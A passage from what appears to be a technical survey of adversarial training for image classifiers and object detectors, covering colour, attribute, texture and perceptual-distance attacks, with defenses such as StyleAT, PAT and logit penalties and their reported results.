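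Random sampling looks better in newer results. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a WideResNet on the same four types of attack. Union accuracy was 30.8% with random sampling, 30.4% with the average loss and 37.4% with the maximum loss. Training took 13, 52 and 61 hours respectively. The 2025 scores come from an easier test, because the L2 bound was half as large as in the 2020 study and StAdv and ReColorAdv used 20 steps instead of 200. The maximum loss gave the best union accuracy in both studies. Random sampling is worth trying first because it takes the least time to train, provided the defender checks each attack separately afterwards.

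Mixing attacks during training can also weaken the defense against each one. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a network trained only on their colour attack labelled 79.7% of standard attacked pictures correctly. Training on a mixture of colour attacks and L-infinity noise lowered this to 71.8%. All the networks trained on the same number of pictures, so the mixture contained fewer of each kind, which may explain some of the loss.

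Training on simultaneous attacks gave the worst results. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a ResNet-32 on ReColorAdv and L-infinity noise optimized together. It kept 19.5% accuracy under ReColorAdv alone, less than half that of the network trained only on ReColorAdv. Against the combined attack it kept 5.2%, while a network trained with TRADES on noise alone kept 22.0%. GAT's results suggest that training on combined changes can work, but GAT used bigger networks and started from one that was already robust to noise. A defender who tries combined training should probably do the same.

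### Adding a colour attack to a trained model

New attacks keep appearing after a classifier is in use, and retraining from scratch each time takes a lot of computation. Fine-tuning on the new attack is faster but may make the network less robust to old ones. To limit this drop in robustness, Dai and colleagues add a penalty to the loss function during both initial training and each round of fine-tuning.

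The penalty concerns the network's logits, the raw scores it gives each class before converting them to probabilities. If $h(x)$ is the list of logits for picture $x$, and $C(x)$ is the set of pictures an attack can make from $x$, the furthest the attack can move the logits is

$$d(x)=\max_{z\in C(x)}\|h(z)-h(x)\|_2$$

The penalty $R$ is the average of $d(x)$ over the training images. Training minimizes the usual adversarial loss plus $\lambda R$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To save time, the program estimates the maximum with a single gradient step.

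The reasoning behind it is a bound on how differently two attacks can affect the same network. If $d_1(x)$ and $d_2(x)$ are the values of $d(x)$ for the two attacks, the gap between the two adversarial losses satisfies, with high probability,

$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\le M\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i)+d_2(x_i)\big)+D$$

Here $M$ limits how quickly the loss can change with the logits, and $D$ is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images $n$ grows. Making $d_1$ small therefore tightens the bound, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to the second attack, because $d_2$ may stay large. TRADES uses a similar penalty with a different measure of distance, which fits with its good scores under ReColorAdv.

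Dai and colleagues first trained a CIFAR-10 network on L2 attacks, then added StAdv, L-infinity and ReColorAdv in turn, with 10 epochs of fine-tuning for each. They compared several fine-tuning methods. The one labelled "weighted replay" in the table draws one known attack per batch, favouring attacks with the highest recent loss. The figures are for the network after the last step, fine-tuning with ReColorAdv added.

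| Fine-tuning | Clean | ReColorAdv | L-infinity | StAdv | Union | Hours for this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 90.4% | 69.0% | 29.6% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 3.1 |
| New attack only, with penalty | 90.5% | 69.3% | 27.4% | 25.8% | 19.2% | 4.2 |
| Weighted replay | 86.6% | 68.1% | 36.0% | 44.8% | 29.4% | 2.3 |
| Weighted replay, with penalty | 87.6% | 72.4% | 36.4% | 58.5% | 34.9% | 3.4 |
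| Maximum loss | 83.6% | 69.3% | 37.8% | 57.5% | 36.0% | 8.5 |

Fine-tuning only on the colour attack is a bad idea, even with the penalty, because it cut accuracy under L-infinity attack from 42.1% to 27.4% with the penalty and from 41.6% to 29.6% without it. Replaying the old attacks prevented this drop. Replay with the penalty took 26.9 hours over the whole sequence, less than half as long as training from scratch with the maximum loss, but its union accuracy was 2.5 points lower.

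Training on the colour attack ReColorAdv barely improved the best of these networks. The network with replay and the penalty scored 72.2% against the attack before it was added to the training set and 72.4% afterwards. With only the initial L2 training, the score was 65.5% with the penalty and 44.9% without it. These scores are probably a few points too high because the tests used only 20 attack steps, but both networks faced the same test. A defender may therefore get most of the available protection against mild recolouring from a penalty on the logits, without running a colour attack in training.

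A penalty that uses random noise instead of an optimized attack takes less compute. Adding a Gaussian version to initial L-infinity training raised accuracy under ReColorAdv from 56.3% to 70.5%, but lowered clean accuracy by 4.9 points and L-infinity accuracy by a similar amount. Random-noise penalties often reduced union accuracy during fine-tuning, so they are suitable only for initial training.

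The benefit of adding attacks one by one may not extend to harder data. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a 10-class subset of ImageNet, Dai and colleagues found that training from scratch on all the attacks gave better results.

### Choosing the attacks and spotting overfitting

The choice of training attacks should depend on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can edit the image file, training should include L-infinity noise, because a network trained only on colour attacks has almost no defense against it. ReColorAdv or the logit penalty suits fine colour adjustments, and composite edits suit large shifts in hue or brightness. It makes sense to test a candidate attack on the existing network before training on it, since each added attack takes time and may reduce clean accuracy. Training ranges can extend somewhat beyond the expected attack, as the doubled ReColorAdv bound showed, but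 should stop before the edits change the correct label.

At least one colour attack should be left out of training and used to test the model. Hsiung and colleagues tested GAT on the same six changes, within the same ranges, that they used to train it. High scores on that test don't show how well GAT would resist ReColorAdv, which can adjust colours much more finely.

Testing a network against a close variant of its training attack can reveal overfitting. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network on the CIELUV version of their ReColorAdv attack, and it scored 45.8% against that version and 43.5% against the RGB version. The RGB version is normally much weaker, and the network trained on L-infinity noise scored 74.9% against it. A network with general resistance to recolouring should have scored higher against the RGB version than against the CIELUV one.

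In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, training on colour attacks helped only with pictures like those used in training. They rotated test pictures by 90 degrees and then attacked their colours. A network retrained on the original data labelled 25.2% of these pictures correctly, compared with 19.4% for one trained on colour attacks against upright pictures. Training on attacked pictures that were also rotated raised accuracy to 71.4%.

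A network can also overfit to the search method, resisting the short gradient search used in training while still making errors elsewhere in the permitted range. Hue is easy to check because it has only one setting, so a tester can try all 360 whole-degree angles on each picture. This would be worthwhile for GAT. Its training search moves the hue by about 64 degrees at a time, and its ImageNet score under the hue attack is 51.0% plus or minus 2.5 points, compared with a variation of only 0.2 points for the ordinary network. The larger spread may mean that the search sometimes misses harmful angles.

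## Adversarial training against texture and attribute edits

Training on attribute edits works in principle like training on colour attacks, but there is no simple formula for an edit such as making a face look older. The defender therefore needs a generative model that can edit the training pictures realistically, which takes far more computation. For face recognition, the best gains are modest, and only part of the protection holds against edits made by a different generator. Defenses against printed textures don't need a generator and have made more progress, though mostly for object detectors.

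### What an attribute edit requires

A generative model $G$ such as StyleGAN turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Similar codes give similar pictures, so moving the code slightly may age a face or turn the head. To attack a training picture $x$ this way, the defender finds a code $l$ that reproduces it and then searches nearby:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\beta} L(\theta,\,G(l+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{where}\quad G(l)\approx x$$

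Each part of this formula causes a difficulty that colour attacks avoid. The generator must produce the kind of pictures the classifier handles, so a face generator can't be used for road signs. Kang and colleagues designed the new attacks in the first version of ImageNet-UA to work without generative models, partly because such models can be fragile. Finding $l$, known as inversion, requires a slow search for every training picture, and if the generator reconstructs the picture poorly, the picture has changed before the attack begins. The same $\beta$ doesn't always allow the same amount of visible change, so only a test with people can show whether an edit of that size preserves the label or the person's identity.

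The same needs arise outside face recognition. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) describes an attack on systems that map roads from a car's cameras. The attack inverts driving photographs into the latent space of a diffusion model, holds the road layout fixed, and uses an extra loss to favour plausible edits, such as changes to shadows and road texture.

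### How StyleAT works

Shapira and colleagues train face recognition networks on a fast version of their BoundStyle attack, a method they call StyleAT.

A face recognition network $F$ turns each photograph into a list of features. The system accepts two photographs as the same person if their features are similar enough. BoundStyle edits one photograph to make its features as unlike those of the enrolled photograph $x_e$ as possible:

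$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\beta}\;\text{sim}\big(F(G(l+\delta)),\,F(x_e)\big)$$

The attack has three stages:

1. Invert the photograph. An encoder estimates the latent code and gradient steps refine it. Further steps adjust the generator, StyleGAN3, so that it reproduces this face accurately and can still edit it.
2. Choose a random starting point within distance $\beta$ of the code.
3. Take a gradient step that makes the features less similar, and pull the code back if it has moved further than $\beta$. The full attack repeats this stage 30 times.

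The version of the attack used in training takes only three gradient steps. On the LFW face photographs, three steps at $\beta=3$ cut an undefended ResNet's accuracy from 99.1% to 51.2%, and 30 steps cut it to 39.5%. Three steps therefore cause about 80% of the accuracy loss that 30 steps cause.

The attack's speed matters because training makes eight passes through 52,269 pairs of photographs, which requires about 418,000 edits. DiffPrivate, the diffusion-based attack, takes 79 seconds per picture, so the edits alone would take roughly 380 GPU-days.

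StyleAT trains on three versions of each photograph: the original, the BoundStyle edit, and the edit with L-infinity noise added by two steps of PGD. For each version it computes a triplet loss:

$$\max\big(0,\;\text{sim}(n,a)-\text{sim}(p,a)+\mu\big)$$

Here $a$ stands for the features of the photograph, $p$ for those of another photograph of the same person, and $n$ for those of the most similar photograph of anyone else in the batch. The loss reaches zero once the matching pair is more similar than the other pair by a margin $\mu$. For ResNet, the total loss is

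$$L=0.35\,L_{\text{clean}}+0.45\,L_{\text{semantic}}+0.20\,L_{\text{pixel}}$$

The clean loss preserves accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the pixel loss counters the faint noise that some attribute attacks add.

### What StyleAT gains

The table shows the share of genuine matches that a ResNet accepts when the attacker has its weights. Neither face dataset was in the training data, and StyleAT's training did not include DiffPrivate.

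| Attack and strength | LFW, undefended | LFW, StyleAT | VGG-Face, undefended | VGG-Face, StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| BoundStyle, 1 | 93.5% | 97.7% | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| BoundStyle, 1.5 | 83.8% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 81.4% |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 70.8% | 84.3% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 39.5% | 50.7% | 34.6% | 35.3% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 71.8% | 86.6% | 30.3% | 41.9% |
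| DiffPrivate, 6 | 33.8% | 47.2% | 17.4% | 18.1% |

StyleAT doesn't lower clean accuracy, although a small loss on harder photographs wouldn't show in scores this close to 100%. Against the strongest BoundStyle edits, it raises accuracy by 11.2 points on LFW, or about 24 of the 216 pairs. On VGG-Face the gain is 0.7 points, or one pair of 156, and the confidence intervals with and without StyleAT overlap at every attack strength. The test covers only 372 pairs in total because the attacks are slow.

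The milder edits are more informative, because people also fail to recognise the person in most of the strongest ones. In the user study, participants recognised the same person in 47.0% of pairs at DiffPrivate's highest strength, and in fewer at BoundStyle's. At BoundStyle's lowest strength, StyleAT gains a little over 4 points on both collections.

A defense can look much stronger when it is tested on edits made against the undefended network. With a second network, RepVGG, StyleAT accepted 88.9% of LFW pairs under DiffPrivate at strength 6 when Shapira and colleagues tested it this way, but only 50.0% when they made the edits against the defended network. Keeping the weights secret may not help much against BoundStyle, because its edits transfer well between networks. Among undefended networks on LFW, BoundStyle edits made for one network fooled the others about 76% as often as they fooled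 the first, compared with 43% for DiffPrivate.

Inverting the training photographs and tuning the generator took about nine GPU-days, but this only has to be done once per training set. Each training run then took about four days on eight GPUs, or 32 GPU-days, and finding good settings required several runs.

All these attacks hide a person's identity. Shapira and colleagues didn't test impersonation, in which an attacker edits a face to match someone else's. They set the acceptance threshold so that 1% of unedited non-matching pairs would pass, but the share of edited impostors that would pass is unknown. Anyone using StyleAT to protect a door or an account should measure that share first.

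### Earlier training with StyleGAN

Researchers had already trained classifiers on StyleGAN edits between 2019 and 2021, with different ways of preserving the label.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, divide the latent code into a coarse part $z_c$, which may affect the label, and a fine part $z_f$, which they assume does not:

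$$P(y\mid z_c,z_f)=P(y\mid z_c)$$

AdvMix keeps the coarse part of a face, replaces the fine part with that of a randomly generated face, and adjusts the replacement by gradient steps. This mainly changes colours, including skin tone and make-up. Training on these images assumes that such changes leave the correct label the same, which is reasonable for a smile detector but would fail for a classifier that detects make-up.

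Training on random mixing raised the smile detector's accuracy under attack only slightly, from 18.6% with ordinary training to 23.5%, while AdvMix raised it to 74.6%. L-infinity training reached 60.9%, possibly because many of the edits are modest colour changes. On the hardest of the four attributes tested, accuracy was only 9.7% with L-infinity training and 48.0% with AdvMix.

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, attack each picture twice, once in its pixels and once in its latent code, and add the two losses:

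$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon}L(\theta,G(l)+\delta,y)+\max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty<\eta}L(\theta,G(l+\lambda),y)$$

The pixel bound $\varepsilon$ is 4/255 and the latent bound $\eta$ is 0.02. Lin and colleagues replaced about 77,000 photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes with StyleGAN reconstructions to avoid errors from imperfect inversion.

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, avoid inversion by starting from images that StyleGAN generates. (Their method is unrelated to GAT, the composite training of Hsiung and colleagues.) They change both the style settings, which control attributes such as viewpoint and colour, and the random noise that controls fine detail. To keep the images realistic, they train only on edits that fool the classifier within about ten steps. When online workers labelled the edited images,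 the majority label was still correct for 98.7% of style edits.

The table compares each method with ordinary training. Each attack uses the same generator as that method's training, and the attack limits differ between rows, so the rows aren't comparable with one another.

| Method and task | Clean, ordinary | Clean, trained | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, smile detection | 90.2% | 92.3% | 18.6% | 74.6% |
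| Lin and colleagues, ten object classes | 74.7% | 78.0% | 0.3% | 20.5% |
| Poursaeed and colleagues, ten scene classes | 88.9% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% |

All three methods raised clean accuracy. Poursaeed and colleagues credit the realism of the edited pictures, which may act as useful extra training data. The gain in Lin and colleagues' test is harder to interpret because every network, including the ordinary one, trained on reconstructions. On the original photographs, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 67.2% and their network scored 74.7%, but they didn't compare their network with an ordinary one trained on those photographs.

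### Printed textures on object detectors

A defender can train a detector to resist printed textures without using a generator. PBCAT, the method that combines patches with faint noise, places its patches at random within each object's box so that the detector can't use them to locate the object. Li and colleagues also use each gradient computation to update both the attack and the network's weights, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training. Their detector never trained on clothing textures, yet its average precision (AP) under AdvTexture was 29.7 points higher than the best earlier defense's.

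The 2026 wavelet filter of Zhang and colleagues, which blurs areas with unusually strong detail, needs no new training at all, because it works with an existing L-infinity-trained detector. These are the AP scores of a Faster R-CNN detector under adaptive attacks:

| Defense | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Filter alone | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| L-infinity training alone | 29.1% | 39.6% |
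| Both | 70.1% | 54.6% |

Under AdvTexture, combining L-infinity training with the filter gains far more than the sum of their separate gains, because the training forces the attacker to use stronger patterns, which the filter can find. PBCAT's scores of 60.2% and 56.4% come from a separate test, so there is no clear winner.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an L-infinity change of $\varepsilon$ can produce wavelet detail of at most $2^i\varepsilon$ at scale $i$. The proof doesn't support their conclusion that any pattern faint enough to escape the filter must also be a small pixel change. Dyeing a whole shirt evenly, for example, adds almost no detail inside the shirt, however large the change in colour. The filter also works on a greyscale copy, where stripes of different colours but equal luma disappear. One of the adaptive attacks penalizes wavelet detail and could in principle have found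 such patterns, yet the defended detector kept 88.0% AP against it. That test used a printed patch, which covers much less of a person than clothing does.

The benefit also depends on the detector. Adding the filter to L-infinity training raised AP under AdvTexture from 30.1% to 66.6% with FCOS, but only from 57.4% to 67.3% with YOLOv8. The filter slowed Faster R-CNN from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per picture. Accuracy on clean pictures of people hardly changed, but the score on COCO, a broader detection benchmark, fell from 0.374 to 0.349. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the less restricted clothing patterns that reduced an L-infinity-trained detector to 6.0% AP in 2025.

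The evidence for image classifiers covers patches but not textures. On an L-infinity-trained ResNet-50, the filter raised the share of pictures on which the model resisted an adversarial patch from 31.5% to 87.5%. The patch was designed to produce the label "umbrella".

### From one generator or texture to another

StyleAT is the only direct test here of whether training with one generator protects against another. Much of its gain against DiffPrivate comes from the pixel noise in training, although the total gain looks as large as the one against BoundStyle. On LFW, the StyleGAN edits account for only about 4 of the 13 points that the ResNet gained at DiffPrivate's highest strength, and about 8 of the 15 it gained at strength 4.

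Latent edits alone give very little protection against added texture. Lin and colleagues tested their networks on attacks from the first version of ImageNet-UA:

| Training | L-infinity | L2 | Gabor | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 38.9% | 42.0% | 50.4% | 19.8% |
| Latent codes only | 0.3% | 5.9% | 5.2% | 22.4% |
| Both | 37.9% | 51.4% | 51.6% | 31.8% |

Pixel training provides almost all the protection against Gabor noise. On the original photographs, adding latent edits lowered accuracy slightly, from 46.2% to 45.4%. Latent edits help considerably against fog, which covers the picture with broad, soft patches.

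Poursaeed and colleagues report much wider protection. Their network kept 52.3% accuracy under recolouring, compared with 60.7% for one trained on ReColorAdv and 37.9% for one trained on PGD. It also kept 39.4% under PGD, although it had never trained on Lp attacks. The most likely reason it differs from Lin and colleagues' latent-only network is that Poursaeed and colleagues also vary StyleGAN's noise inputs, which adds changes in fine detail to the training pictures. Such a high PGD score is unusual without Lp training, and a defender should confirm it with AutoAttack before relying on it.

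Protection also depends on which edits the generator tends to produce. Gowal and colleagues trained a StyleGAN on coloured digits, 99.9% of them red, and used its edits to train a simple classifier. On red, green and blue digits, the classifier scored 53.6% after training on random edits and 85.0% after training on optimized ones, because the optimizer found the rare green and blue versions. But optimization can't produce an edit that the generator is unable to make, so a defender should also test with a second generator, preferably one trained on different pictures, and with a plain pixel attack.

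## Training against a perceptual distance

Training on a colour or texture attack protects a classifier mainly against that attack and similar ones. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is meant to avoid having to choose an attack. It trains on any change that is small under LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's activations, so one limit covers faint noise, slight warping and mild recolouring. PAT networks resist mild recolouring and several other attacks they never trained on, but against wide colour changes they do slightly worse than networks with ordinary L-infinity training.

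### What LPIPS measures

Laidlaw and colleagues, who introduced PAT, wanted to train on every change that people can't see. Nobody can compute that set directly, so they approximated it with LPIPS, which in their perceptibility study had closely tracked how often people noticed each attack.

To compare two pictures, the program runs both through a convolutional network. At each position in layer $l$, the network produces a list of activations, one per channel. The program rescales each list to length 1, which gives $\hat g_l(x)$, and divides by the square root of the number of positions, $w_l h_l$. Joining the results from all $L$ layers gives one long list $\phi(x)$, and LPIPS is the distance between two such lists:

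$$\phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\ldots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right),\qquad d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Suppose a layer has two channels, and the activations at one position change from (3, 4) to (4, 3). Rescaled to unit length, these become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. If the same change happens at every position and no other layer changes, the LPIPS distance is 0.28. If it happens at only a quarter of the positions, the distance is 0.14. A change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) adds nothing to the distance, because both rescale to (0.6, 0.8).

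The AlexNet version uses five layers whose activations are never negative, so the distance can't exceed $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with limits of 0.5 and 1.

PAT keeps the usual adversarial training objective but bounds the LPIPS distance $d$ instead of the Lp distance, so the inner maximum covers every image $\tilde x$ with $d(\tilde x,x)\le\varepsilon$.

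In externally bounded PAT, the distance comes from a separate network with fixed weights, here AlexNet. In self-bounded PAT, it comes from the classifier's own activations, so it changes as the classifier learns. Laidlaw and colleagues found that even an untrained network gives a distance that matches human perception better than L2 does, which eases the concern that self-bounded PAT may be circular.

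The two versions can give very different accuracies for the same classifier. Under the strongest attack, one PAT network on ImageNet-100 kept 39.6% accuracy when LPIPS distance was measured with the network itself, and 2.4% when it was measured with AlexNet. The limits were 0.25 and 0.5 respectively, because AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large. Tests should therefore measure distance with a fixed outside network, so that the limit is the same for every classifier.

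### The Lagrangian attack and its fast version

An attack within an L-infinity bound can simply clip any pixel value that has moved too far. LPIPS offers no such shortcut, because its limit depends on a whole network. The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) therefore turns the limit into a penalty:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\;\Big[\max_{i\ne y}z_i(\tilde x)-z_y(\tilde x)\Big]-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

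$z_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$. The first part is positive when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one. The second part is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it.

The attack works as follows:

1. Add very faint random noise to the picture and set $\lambda$ to 0.01.
2. Take a series of gradient steps, 40 in the published tests. Before each step, try a small move in the same direction to estimate how fast LPIPS changes, then scale the step to cover a chosen LPIPS distance. That distance shrinks from $\varepsilon$ to a tenth of $\varepsilon$ over the series.
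3. If the picture ends up outside the limit, multiply $\lambda$ by 10. Run the series five times in all.
4. If the picture is still outside, move it back within the limit.

A second attack, perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD), is closer to ordinary PGD. At each step it approximates the direction that raises the loss most for a given LPIPS distance, then projects the image back onto the permitted set. It is usually weaker than LPA.

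LPA is too slow to run on every training batch, so PAT uses Fast-LPA, which runs the series once, with 10 steps, while $\lambda$ rises from about 1 to 10. With self-bounding, Fast-LPA needs 21 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with 10 of each for PGD. External bounding raises this to 31 forward and 21 backward passes. Self-bounded training took about 12 hours on one consumer graphics card for CIFAR-10 and about five days on four cards for ImageNet-100.

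Fast-LPA also skips the final step that brings pictures back within the limit, so some training pictures lie outside it. When Laidlaw and colleagues restored this step, union accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.4 without the step had much the same effect, so the benefit of skipping it probably comes from training on slightly larger changes.

PAT also attacks only the pictures that the classifier already labels correctly. Attacking every picture raised union accuracy to 26.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.4% to 74.5%.

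### Results against mild recolouring and other small changes

The 2020 ImageNet-100 results use the medium bounds from the perceptibility study (0.06 for ReColorAdv). Union accuracy covers the five attacks in the table.

| Training | Clean | ReColorAdv | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 37.5% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
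| L2 | 75.3% | 31.2% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 12.3% |
| ReColorAdv | 90.1% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 32.5% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7% | 40.8% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 25.5% |

Self-bounded PAT has by far the best union accuracy, although it was not trained on any of these attacks. It is more accurate than L2 training under StAdv and ReColorAdv, but slightly less accurate under the other three attacks.

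PAT's clean accuracy is 16.5 points below that of the ordinary network. Training on ReColorAdv doesn't reduce clean accuracy, and it gives 24 points more accuracy than PAT under ReColorAdv. PAT makes sense here only if the attacker may also use other kinds of small changes.

On CIFAR-10, PAT looks better as a colour defense:

| Training | Clean | ReColorAdv | L-infinity | Union of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
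| L-infinity | 86.8% | 54.5% | 49.0% | 1.0% |
| ReColorAdv | 93.4% | 65.0% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| ReColorAdv, double bound | 92.0% | 81.2% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Four attacks, maximum loss | 84.0% | 63.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
| Manifold regularization | 72.1% | 63.1% | 36.8% | 21.2% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 71.0% | 30.2% | 21.9% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 67.5% | 28.7% | 27.8% |

Self-bounded PAT is 6 points more accurate against ReColorAdv than a network trained on that attack. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that this was because PAT trains on a wider range of changes. Their network trained on ReColorAdv at double the bound did better still, which supports this explanation. PAT also matches the union accuracy of training on all four attacks with the maximum loss, in about a quarter of the time.

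Manifold regularization, which Jin and Rinard proposed in 2020, adds a penalty intended to keep the network's output stable around each training picture, without running any attack during training. In this comparison it nearly matches self-bounded PAT on union accuracy and is better against L-infinity noise, but its clean accuracy is 10 points lower.

The gap between the two PAT networks is weak evidence of which source of LPIPS is better, because the test attacks exceeded the networks' training limits by different amounts. The attacks in the CIFAR-10 test moved pictures an average LPIPS distance of 1.13 by AlexNet's measure, 13% beyond the training limit of 1. For the self-bounded network, the average was 0.88, or 76% beyond its limit of 0.5. An AlexNet-bounded network with a limit of 0.7 had 80.0% clean accuracy and 16.7% union accuracy, much closer to the self-bounded network's results.

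Accuracy under ReColorAdv depends much less on these settings. It stayed between 66% and 74% across all the CIFAR-10 variants of PAT that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, while union accuracy ranged from 5% to 28%. A defender who cares mainly about mild recolouring can therefore choose the settings that preserve the most clean accuracy.

LPIPS helps because, unlike an Lp norm, it gives similar distances to attacks that people notice about equally often. The overlap between attacks on ImageNet-100 also suggests that it helps. Nearly every image vulnerable to L2 or StAdv was also vulnerable to LPA, but the images vulnerable to L2 only partly overlapped with those vulnerable to StAdv.

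### Wide colour changes

Hsiung and colleagues tested both CIFAR-10 PAT networks in 2023 against their composite attack.

| Training | Clean | Five edits, random order | Five edits, learned order | Edits + noise, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 59.7% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 87.0% | 31.5% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 28.9% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 23.4% | 12.2% | 2.5% |

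Both PAT networks score below the L-infinity network in every column, and far below the ordinary network under the five edits alone. Their lower clean accuracy explains only part of this. Under the learned order, the L-infinity network keeps 24.5% of its clean accuracy, while self-bounded PAT keeps 21.2%. If self-bounded PAT had also kept 24.5%, it would have scored 20.2%. Lower clean accuracy therefore accounts for about 1 point of the 3.8-point gap, and greater sensitivity to the edits accounts for the rest.

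PAT was not designed to cover such changes. An LPIPS limit small enough to exclude visible edits also excludes a green car turned purple, though it is still clearly a car. The composite attack can rotate the hue by any angle, which probably takes most colourful pictures far outside the training limit. Training on the edits themselves works much better against large edits. The composite-trained GAT-f network had 82.3% clean accuracy, almost the same as self-bounded PAT, and kept 66.0% under the learned order.

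Results on randomly damaged images are better overall, but show a similar weak point. On ImageNet-100, self-bounded PAT reduced the rise in errors, measured as a ratio to AlexNet's, from 0.55 to 0.37. For the weather group, the ratio was 0.60, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 0.56. On CIFAR-10, the weather ratio improved from 1.03 to 0.90.

### Faint changes that LPIPS overrates

An LPIPS limit can also exclude changes that are hard to see. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, searched for pixel noise that would maximise LPIPS. By changing each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255, they raised the distance above 0.5 for nearly all ImageNet-100 validation pictures.

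They describe such noise as nearly imperceptible, which may understate how visible it is. Workers in the perceptibility study noticed L-infinity changes of only 8 steps in 39% of pairs. Still, an attacker can change LPIPS much more than the picture's appearance, because LPIPS depends on a network that is itself vulnerable to adversarial examples.

R-LPIPS is an adversarially trained version of LPIPS. LPIPS usually gives each channel a weight learned from people's judgements about which of two altered pictures looks closer to an original, though Laidlaw and colleagues left these weights out. Ghazanfari and colleagues relearned the weights while adding worst-case noise to one of the altered pictures. On one group of distortions, an attack of up to 8 steps cut the original metric's agreement with people from 83.5% to 68.4%, and that of R-LPIPS from 83.0% to 74.8%.

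They then replaced LPIPS with R-LPIPS in the two perceptual attacks and ran them on the CIFAR-10 PAT networks with a limit of 0.5:

| Network | PPGD, LPIPS | PPGD, R-LPIPS | LPA, LPIPS | LPA, R-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, self-bounded | 13.1% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 26.6% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 0.2% |

The new attacks break both networks almost completely, but LPA had already come close with the original metric. R-LPIPS also assigns much smaller distances to faint noise than the original metric does, so a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker add more of it, and some of the fall in accuracy may reflect these larger changes. Ghazanfari and colleagues call the changes in their sample pictures invisible, but a fair comparison would match the two attacks by how often people notice the changes.

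Neither metric is an especially good guide to how people judge colour changes. Without any attack, LPIPS matched people's judgements of colour distortions 65.5% of the time and R-LPIPS 65.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. People may disagree more among themselves about colour, which would limit any metric's score. A defender should look at a sample of the recoloured pictures an LPIPS limit allows before relying on it.

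### Penalizing variation

PAT widens the set of training attacks. Another approach is to make the network's features less sensitive to whatever attack it already trains on. The penalty on logits described earlier, which Dai and colleagues published in 2025, grew out of variation regularization. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, define the variation of a network's features $h$ over an attack's permitted pictures $N(x)$ as

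$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

This is the furthest apart that two attacked versions of the same picture can be, averaged over pictures. Let $S$ be the set of changes used in training and $T$ a larger set that contains it. The worst picture in $S$ and the worst in $T$ both belong to $T$, so their features can differ by at most the variation over $T$. This limits how much worse the loss can get:

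$$\mathcal{L}_T-\mathcal{L}_S\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

Here $\rho$ limits how quickly the loss changes with the network's output, and $\sigma$ limits how quickly the output changes with the features.

The defender knows $S$ but not $T$, so reducing variation over $S$ helps only if it also limits variation over $T$. The 2022 paper proves that it does for linear feature extractors when $T$ adds another Lp ball to $S$, under a condition on their weights. For ResNet-18 networks, measurements on 315 saved models for each training attack fit a similar pattern between L-infinity and L2 changes, but they didn't cover colour changes. A network could respond very little to pixel noise and still respond strongly to hue, so small variation over noise wouldn't guarantee small variation over colour.

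In practice, training adds the variation to the adversarial loss with a weight $\lambda$:

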